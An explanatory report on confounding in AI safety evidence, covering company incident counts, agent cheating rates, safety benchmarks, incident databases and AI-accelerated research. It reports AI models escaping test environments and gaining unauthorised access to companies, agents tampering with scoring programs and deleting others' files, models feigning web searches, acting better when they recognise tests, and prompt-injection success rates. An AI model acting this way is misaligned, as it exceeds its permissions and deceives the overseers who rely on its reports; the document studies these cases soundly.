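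One company's disclosure can also raise another's count of reported incidents. After OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and four other organisations, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. It found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three companies, as Digital Trends reports in *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. A developer that did no such review would have nothing to report, even if its models had done the same.

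Reporting serious incidents can improve a company's grade for information sharing in the index, but the incidents themselves can lower its grade for current harms. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the cases that OpenAI published in September and October could not affect its score.

Independent collections do not solve the problem, because each has its own sources and rules. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* counts 3,607 unverified user reports, about 41% of which describe no real damage. Most of its published reports come from places such as the code-sharing site GitHub and two discussion forums, so companies that sell to programmers are likely to be overrepresented. Collections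 also differ in what they count as one entry. In the OECD's incident monitor, the single entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) covers breaches at several companies.

### Different models from the same company

Tests can avoid most of these difficulties, because the tester decides how many times each model runs and looks for misbehaviour in the same way every time. Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores it, and averages that share over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

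| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the company's size, country, owner or founders cannot explain why one cheated in 8.0% of runs and the other in 62.8%. This gap is nearly nine-tenths of the range across all 20 models in the test. It must be due to some difference between the models, such as their training, their general ability or the fact that Flash models are Google's cheaper, faster line.

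Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. According to Faisal, the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon came out six days apart, and chance could explain part of the ten-point difference between them, but not a gap of 55 points.

Company size could still have an effect, since all of Google's models might cheat more if Google were a smaller company. But this comparison shows that a company has no single cheating rate to compare with another's. As an invented example, if people used Gemini 3.8 Flash for 90% of their tasks and Gemini 4 Neon for the other 10%, Google's average would be 57.3%, which is worse than Grok 4.7's rate. If the shares were reversed, it would be 13.5%. An analyst who represents each company by its newest or best model could therefore reach a different conclusion from one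 who weights models by use.

The choice of test also matters. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Nvidia is one of the world's most valuable companies, but its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November. Attacks on it succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

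Tests can also undercount cheating, because the tester may miss some of it. UK AISI used an automated monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. A model that hides its cheating well would score better than it should. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Money, reputation and founders

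Where larger companies do have better records, one possible reason is that they can pay for safety work:

size → safety budget → safety record

Company size most plausibly explains scores on the expensive parts of the index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test for a range of dangerous abilities, bring in outside testers and pay people who find faults. But much of what the reviewers wanted costs little. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, although Google and Meta could easily afford to publish one. The Future of Life Institute describes its recommendations to companies as achievable with "relatively modest effort". Companies with enough money don't always do the expensive work either. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how far AI increases people's ability to cause harm, for its flagship model in the index.

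The causation could also run in reverse, if a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff:

safety record → reputation → customers and staff → size

A good safety record could help a company grow, because a business that lets agents work unsupervised has good reason to prefer a model that rarely cheats. But caution can also lose customers, as when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model in early 2026 and gave up the contract. If safety led to growth, the safety record would have improved before the company grew, and one year of grades is not enough to establish that order. If growth then paid for more safety work, size and safety would each cause the other.

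Or a common cause may drive both:

size ← founders' aims, age and country → safety record

Age fits the grades better than ownership does. The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023 and are based in different parts of the world. Young companies have had less time to grow, write policies and do safety research. But Anthropic, founded only two years earlier, has the highest score. Anyone who checks enough traits of nine companies will also find one that fits the grades.

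A company's country could affect its grade even if all companies were equally careful. Voluntary safety commitments are common in the United States, while Chinese companies work under binding rules and draft standards. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law for this reason, and suggests that Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments partly because of what regulators there expect. Country also affects access to chips, so it could create a correlation between compute and grades.

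The founders' aims are the hardest explanation to test. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the founders of OpenAI and DeepMind also spoke early about the dangers of AI. So did Elon Musk, but his company xAI has a failing grade, and reviewers noted a gap between his public statements and the company's conduct. Musk's real priorities may have been different, but inferring them from xAI's safety record would make the explanation circular. A company's legal structure is better evidence, because founders usually choose it before there is any record to explain. But the index's grades already include credit for structures that put safety above profit, so some correlation between founders' aims and grades is built into the measure.

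## Benchmark scores and harm in use

Some people conclude from rising benchmark scores that more capable models are safer, because these models also do better on many safety benchmarks. Others conclude that more capable models do more harm, because reports of harm have risen along with the scores. Both could be true, since a model can be safer in each use while wider use raises total harm. But each conclusion rests on a correlation that could have other causes.

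### What safety benchmarks measure

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which cover mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, as Ruan and colleagues did, but kept only the first component:

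$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_b w_b\,B_{ib}$$

Here B_ib is model i's rescaled score on benchmark b, and w_b is that benchmark's weight. The resulting capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark scores. Ren and colleagues then tested the models on safety benchmarks, arranged every score so that higher meant safer, and compared the models' safety and capability rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

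| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
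| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The first four safety benchmarks in the table correlate with capability about as strongly as the capability benchmarks correlate with one another, which is 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues put around half of the safety benchmarks in this group. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety, and they criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on a set of bias questions as a safety result when those scores had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

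For one measure they could show exactly how capability gets in. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. If c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence, the score is:

$$\text{Brier} = E\big[(p-c)^2\big] + E\big[p(1-p)\big]$$

The first term of the Brier score is the calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Across real chat models, better Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure based on calibration error alone correlated with it at only 0.20.

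### What later studies changed

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a broader version with 53 models and 48 usable benchmarks, and partly confirmed the result. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another, although the relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, was more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias. For example, one BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which one is strong. The right answer is that we can't know from the text. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

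Refusal was an exception because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so no single ability explains both. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) similarly found that one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation across 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77%, so a model can be safe in one sense and not in another.

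Some of the correlation with capability may come from how testers ask and score their questions. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that changing the same questions from open-ended to multiple choice changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. Ren and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and several of their capability benchmarks are also multiple choice. Training on the test task could therefore raise scores on both without making a model more truthful.

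The choice of metric matters too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Over 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with a knowledge benchmark, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answers "unsafe" would get:

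$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} = 0.69$$

where π is the share of records that really are unsafe. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than this, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

Wang and colleagues also show how misleading a small sample can be. The correlation of 0.16 was 0.85 over their first nine models. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks disappeared as they added models, with the correlation going from −0.64 over seven models to 0.02 over 18. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, which is better but still few. If we treat the models as independent, Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.33 with capability has a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so it could correlate with capability nearly as strongly as some capability benchmarks correlate with each other.

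The evidence on how models act is more mixed. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, Wang and colleagues found that more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents take harmful actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's chatbot rating. Higher scores are therefore poor evidence that a model will act on the right answer, even though they are fairly good evidence that it can give the right answer.

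### Why a correlated benchmark can still be useful

The correlation could exist because capability makes models safer in some respects. A model that knows which drugs are dangerous to combine will give fewer dangerous answers, and patients benefit whether or not anyone calls this safety research. Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with where researchers should put their effort, and argue that safety researchers may do more good elsewhere if larger models will solve a problem anyway.

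A confounder could also produce the correlation:

capability ← company's budget → safety training → safety score

Rich companies can pay for both large training runs and careful safety training. If they do, even a perfect measure of safety training would correlate with capability, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the benchmark because of that correlation. Ren and colleagues read a high correlation as a sign that the benchmark measures capability, but their data cannot rule out that company wealth explains it.

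Comparing versions of one model avoids much of the problem. If a developer applies a new safety method to a model and its capability score stays the same, a better safety score cannot come from greater capability. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model. They doubt researchers will limit it to such comparisons, because a popular benchmark puts pressure on them to raise the score in the easiest way.

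A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, either. A benchmark with random scores would have a correlation near zero with capability and with everything else. WMDP has one of the strongest correlations in the table, but it is still useful because it tracks a danger that grows with capability.

### Why reported incidents rise

The claim that rising scores cause rising harm usually relies on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) gives full-year totals of 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

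Members of the public submit news stories to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which qualify and combine stories about the same event. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, so a near miss can count as much as a death. One entry can also cover thousands of victims, such as the Dutch families whom officials wrongly accused of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that the figures for past years keep changing, so comparing a new count with an old copy of last year's gives the wrong growth rate.

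Other methods give very different totals. The OECD's monitor, which collects news automatically in many languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. One of the monitor's entries, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026), is a news story about another organisation's count of incidents.

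Nobody knows what share of AI harms any of these collections catches. For comparison, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the American reporting system. Without such a figure for AI, growth in reports is hard to interpret, because incident counts also depend on exposure and on the chance of a report, as they do for companies. Reports grew by 55% in 2025. If use had grown by 30% and the chance of a report by 20% (both invented figures), reports would have grown by 56% with no change in harm per use.

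Adoption has certainly risen. Generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. But adoption is not simply a confounder, because people use AI more when it gets better:

capability → adoption → harm

Dividing harms by the number of users removes this path. That suits a customer who wants to know how risky one session is, but a government that wants to know how many people better models will harm should use total harms.

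Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that part of the rise reflects greater media scrutiny. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to allow for attention in *Scheming in the wild*. They searched AI conversations posted on X for signs of scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals its users do not share, and for related behaviour. From October 2025 to March 2026, monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. If attention alone had driven the rise, we would expect the two to grow at similar rates. The comparison does not rule out that people used agents more, or became more likely to post screenshots when agents misbehaved.

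### The changing mix of harms

The total also combines different kinds of events. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the database's entries by type and cause. The share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share caused intentionally has risen. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation have made up a growing share since 2022, and about half of all reports now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. In Booth's breakdown, reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022.

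This pattern fits the idea that better models fail less often but are more useful to criminals. However, the share of failures can fall while their number rises. If failures rose from 50 to 80 and scams from 50 to 160, to use invented figures, the share of failures would fall from a half to a third even though their number grew by 60%. The sources also differ on misinformation. The tracker shows its share rising since 2022, while Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. They may be counting different years and categories, and Booth notes that researchers have not fully validated the language model that sorted the reports he used.

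More capable video generators probably contributed to the growth in scams, since convincing fake video became possible only when the generators improved. But they also became cheaper and easier to use over the same years. The benchmarks in this field mostly test language models, so higher scores are weak evidence about video generators. Outsiders also can't match most harms to a particular model's score. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, because scam victims seldom learn which tool the criminal used.

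### Confounding by indication

Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so people who take those drugs often do worse than people who take milder ones. Medical researchers call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment (the indication) also affects the outcome. Comparisons of AI models can be confounded in the same way, because people bring their riskiest tasks to the most capable models. Developers also give those models the strongest safeguards, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction.

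In the following invented case, each model has a million sessions.

| Invented example | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Risky sessions | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Harms per risky session | 4 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 |
| Harms in risky sessions | 360 | 80 |
| Routine sessions | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Harms per routine session | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Harms in routine sessions | 1 | 18 |
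| Total harms | 361 | 98 |

The strong model is half as harmful in each kind of use, yet it causes 3.7 times as many harms. To compare the models fairly, an analyst can apply the same mix of sessions to both:

$$\text{harms per session} = \sum_u s_u\,h_{m,u}$$

Here s_u is the share of sessions of type u, and h_{m,u} is model m's rate of harm in those sessions. If half of each model's sessions were risky and half routine, the strong model would cause 205 harms in a million sessions and the weak one 410. The weak model would also cause twice as many harms with any other mix, as long as both models had the same one.

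Whether the strong model prevents harm depends on what its users would have done without it, which the table does not show. If they had brought the same tasks to the weak model, there would have been 722 harms instead of 361. If they had instead avoided the risky tasks and used the weak model as its present users do, there would have been 98. In that case, the strong model adds 263 harms by making risky uses attractive.

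The table also does not separate the effect of capability from the effect of safeguards. If the strong model without its safeguards would cause 12 harms in 10,000 risky sessions, then capability raised the risk from 8 to 12 and the safeguards cut it to 4. An analyst who credited the low rate to capability might decide that the safeguards were unnecessary.

The mix of uses also affects what we can learn from a benchmark. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) illustrates a way to correct for this. For each kind of harmful request, the correction multiplies how often a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. A model that refuses every kind about equally often can still do most of its damage through a few common kinds. The correction needs data on real use, and public collections of conversations may not be typical of it.

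### Waymo and the value of a known denominator

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, knows exactly how far its cars have driven, so it can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. It reports far fewer injury crashes over the same distance. No chatbot company has published anything similar. Chatbots also lack an obvious human baseline, because nobody knows what their users would have done without them.

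Knowing how many miles the cars drove accounts for exposure but not for confounding. A mile on a dry, quiet street is safer than a mile on an icy road, and Waymo decides where and when its cars run. The comparison is fair only if the human drivers covered similar roads in the same cities, at similar times and in similar weather. If Waymo started or stopped offering freeway rides, the change in its mix of roads could also alter its average crash rate, even if its software stayed the same.

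The comparison also depends on crashes being recorded equally well for Waymo and human drivers. Two drivers may settle a minor crash between themselves, while a Waymo car's cameras would record it, which would make Waymo look worse than it is. The human drivers presumably include some who are drunk or tired, so a sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat.

These problems matter less when the gap in crash rates is large. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If the cars were really no safer, the human miles would have to be five times as dangerous as Waymo's to produce that gap. A bias that large is unlikely after reasonable matching for roads and cities. But a small difference in roads or weather could fully explain a gap of 10%. Waymo reports a large gap, so its cars are probably safer per mile, although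 the true gap could be larger or smaller than the company reports.

### When harms lead to tests and fixes

Harm can also be the cause of the safety measures that we want to evaluate:

harm → new tests and restrictions

After an update to xAI's Grok in December 2025, users made sexualised images of real women and minors; one estimate put the rate at 6,700 images an hour. Booth reports that xAI then limited image generation to paying subscribers and blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. An analyst who compared companies a month later might find that those with new restrictions had the most incidents, and conclude that restrictions do not work. To judge their effect, the analyst would have to compare the rate of harm before and after the restrictions, and account for the possibility that it would have fallen without them, since an outcry tends to come when the rate is unusually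 high.

OpenAI builds one of its standard safety evaluations, Challenging Prompts, from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. This can make a new model look better than it is. For example, two models might each fail on 10% of prompts, but on unrelated ones. On a test built from the older model's failures, the older model will fail every prompt and the newer one only 10%, although they are equally safe in use.

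### Do tests predict behaviour after release?

A clean test result can rule out common failures more easily than rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should ask which claims a safety test can establish, rather than whether such tests work. In one of its examples, a model that does harm on 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 prompts in a test. A model that does harm on one prompt in 10,000 has a 95% chance of passing, and would still cause about 100 harms in a million similar sessions.

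Real sessions also differ from test prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. In a medical study it describes, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the most direct test of the link between benchmark scores and harm in use. The team took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After release, the same grader measured how often each kind occurred in real use. The study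 covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, and for GPT-5.4 the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results.

Where a comparison was possible, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. Challenging Prompts, a conventional safety test made from real failures, was right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. It therefore gave OpenAI very little information about whether its next model would misbehave more or less.

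The simulation's forecasts of the rates themselves had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and a forecast can get a high correlation just by reproducing those differences. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed substantially, but in only three of the nine that did not. Its largest error was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this to technical differences between the simulation and the real service, and estimate that without them the largest error would have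 been about 2.5-fold.

One reason ordinary tests predict so poorly may be that models can recognise them. A model that behaves better when it notices a test will look safer than it is. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified as tests at least 98.9% of conversations from ordinary tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the simulation without OpenAI's records. Using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the simulation correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave more. Its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Both versions measure misbehaviour rather than harm. They replace a single answer and stop there, so they cannot show what the user would have done next.

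## AI capability and the speed of AI research

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. Better models may therefore speed up research, and faster research produces better models:

capability ⇄ research speed

This is simultaneity, and it means that the correlation between the two mixes both effects. The following equations describe a set of invented companies:

$$A = 0.4R + v \qquad R = 0.5A + u$$

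A is the capability of a company's models and R is the speed of its research, both measured as differences from the average company. One more unit of research speed directly raises capability by 0.4, and one more unit of capability directly raises research speed by 0.5. The term v covers everything else that affects capability, such as good training data, and u covers everything else that affects research speed, such as skilled staff. The two terms are independent and have the same variance.

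An analyst who knows only A and R might regress A on R, which means fitting the straight line that best predicts capability from research speed, and treat the slope as the effect. Solving the equations shows what the analyst would find:

$$A = \frac{v + 0.4u}{0.8} \qquad R = \frac{u + 0.5v}{0.8}$$

The slope is the covariance of A and R divided by the variance of R. The common variance and the factors of 0.8 cancel, leaving:

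$$\text{slope} = \frac{0.4 + 0.5}{1 + 0.5^2} = 0.72$$

The regression estimate is nearly double the true effect of 0.4. A company with unusually good data has better models, which speed up its research, so the regression counts the data's effect on capability as an effect of research speed. Even if research speed had no effect on capability, the slope would be 0.5/1.25, or 0.4.

The error depends on why companies differ. The slope would be the correct 0.4 if they differed only in u, but 2 if they differed only in v. A researcher who wants to measure one effect therefore needs changes in its cause that come from outside the loop.

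### Time saved on a task

Researchers can create such changes by deciding at random when people may use AI. The evaluation group METR did this in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source software developers. The developers listed tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. With the AI tools of February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

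The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed, wrongly, that it had cut it by 20%. The slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, but the developers' mistake is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports, which make up much of the evidence on how AI helps researchers.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less. The intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

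METR does not trust these figures, because AI had become so popular that people avoided working without it. Some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

Suppose developers have 100 tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time on 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 20% overall. If the developers keep half of the tasks on which AI helps out of the trial, the trial will show a saving of 12.5%. The random assignment still works, but the trial measures the effect on an unrepresentative set of tasks.

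Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to the group without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The finished tasks in the two groups may therefore differ in ways other than AI use. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest ones, leaving them out would make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds for these developers, and that AI sped them up more in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls the data very weak evidence for how much more. It is also hard to tell whether some errors raise or lower the estimates. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken, and some chose different kinds of task when they had agents. METR could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but people who won't do half their work without AI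 are even less likely to accept that.

### From tasks to research output

A trial like this measures the time saved on a task. Research also involves choosing ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results, so faster coding does not necessarily speed up the whole process by as much.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa nevertheless concludes from several economic models that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can do. Others at METR disagree. One simple model shows what the conclusion depends on:

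$$\text{research output} = \text{code}^{\,s} \times \text{other work}^{\,1-s}$$

If s is 0.4 (an invented value) and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.4, or 2.3. If half of the new code is padding, output rises by a factor of 1.7. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which counting lines cannot test.

Staff give much higher figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October 2026. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already judged that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size and framing, and because people find such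 questions hard to answer accurately.

Testing the models directly avoids these problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research and development (R&D) and found that these skills were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Such tests can show that a model is able to help with research, but not how much faster a company works because of it.

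### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The progress of a company's models is closer to what the claim is about, and here the accounts conflict.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the assessment | METR, using internal data | The company |
| Date | November 2026 | October 2026 |
| Finding | Models improving about twice as fast as before | No significant acceleration |
| Main cause given | Help from AI, for most of the speed-up | Compute and organisation, for one model that beat the trend |

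The account of Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's team interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, along with records of training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

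The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Since October 2025, scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

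Underestimating Anthropic's earlier progress would inflate the estimated acceleration, which is the ratio of its current rate of progress to its earlier rate. If earlier progress was 25% faster than the data show (a hypothetical figure), the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5, even though the current rate would be unchanged.

Selection bias may hide a lasting change in the pace of progress from outsiders, who see only released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. Newer internal models make a lasting change look more likely, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

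METR relied on more than this index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on companies for this kind of access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could lose it some of that access.

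Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating parts of Google DeepMind's research but had not significantly accelerated the process from end to end. AI wrote most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

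The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports on an interview with the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Things may have changed since October, and a company's chief has reason to present its technology as powerful.

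But both statements could be true. Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so progress may slow down unless the effort behind it grows. AI could then be a major reason Google's progress has stayed steady. We cannot tell from a steady trend whether AI helped, because the trend does not show how fast the lab would have moved without it.

Google's figures also show why the amount of work AI does is a poor measure of acceleration. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs. But AI can write most of a company's code without making the company's models improve any faster, if other parts of the work limit the speed of progress.

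### How much of the acceleration came from AI

The index can show that Anthropic's progress accelerated, but not why. METR's team guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It also thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Simultaneity could produce such a sequence. In the invented equations, a one-unit rise in v, for instance from better data, raises capability by 1.25 units and research speed by 0.625. An observer who missed the better data could easily credit the whole change to AI.

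*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR could confidently rule out growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, because compute had not grown fast enough. Hiring is harder to rule out because one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

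Compute for experiments is another candidate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software depends on researchers' work L and on the compute C with which they test their ideas:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and the company has good reason to provide K times as much compute. Progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K. Tadepalli attributes 55% of this gain to the researchers' extra productivity and 45% to the extra compute. Dividing METR's 80% the same way attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute. This split depends on compute not becoming more expensive as the company uses more of it. If it does, the company would add less, and AI's share would be larger.

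The two figures answer different questions. In Tadepalli's account, research compute is a mediator:

AI help → research compute → research speed

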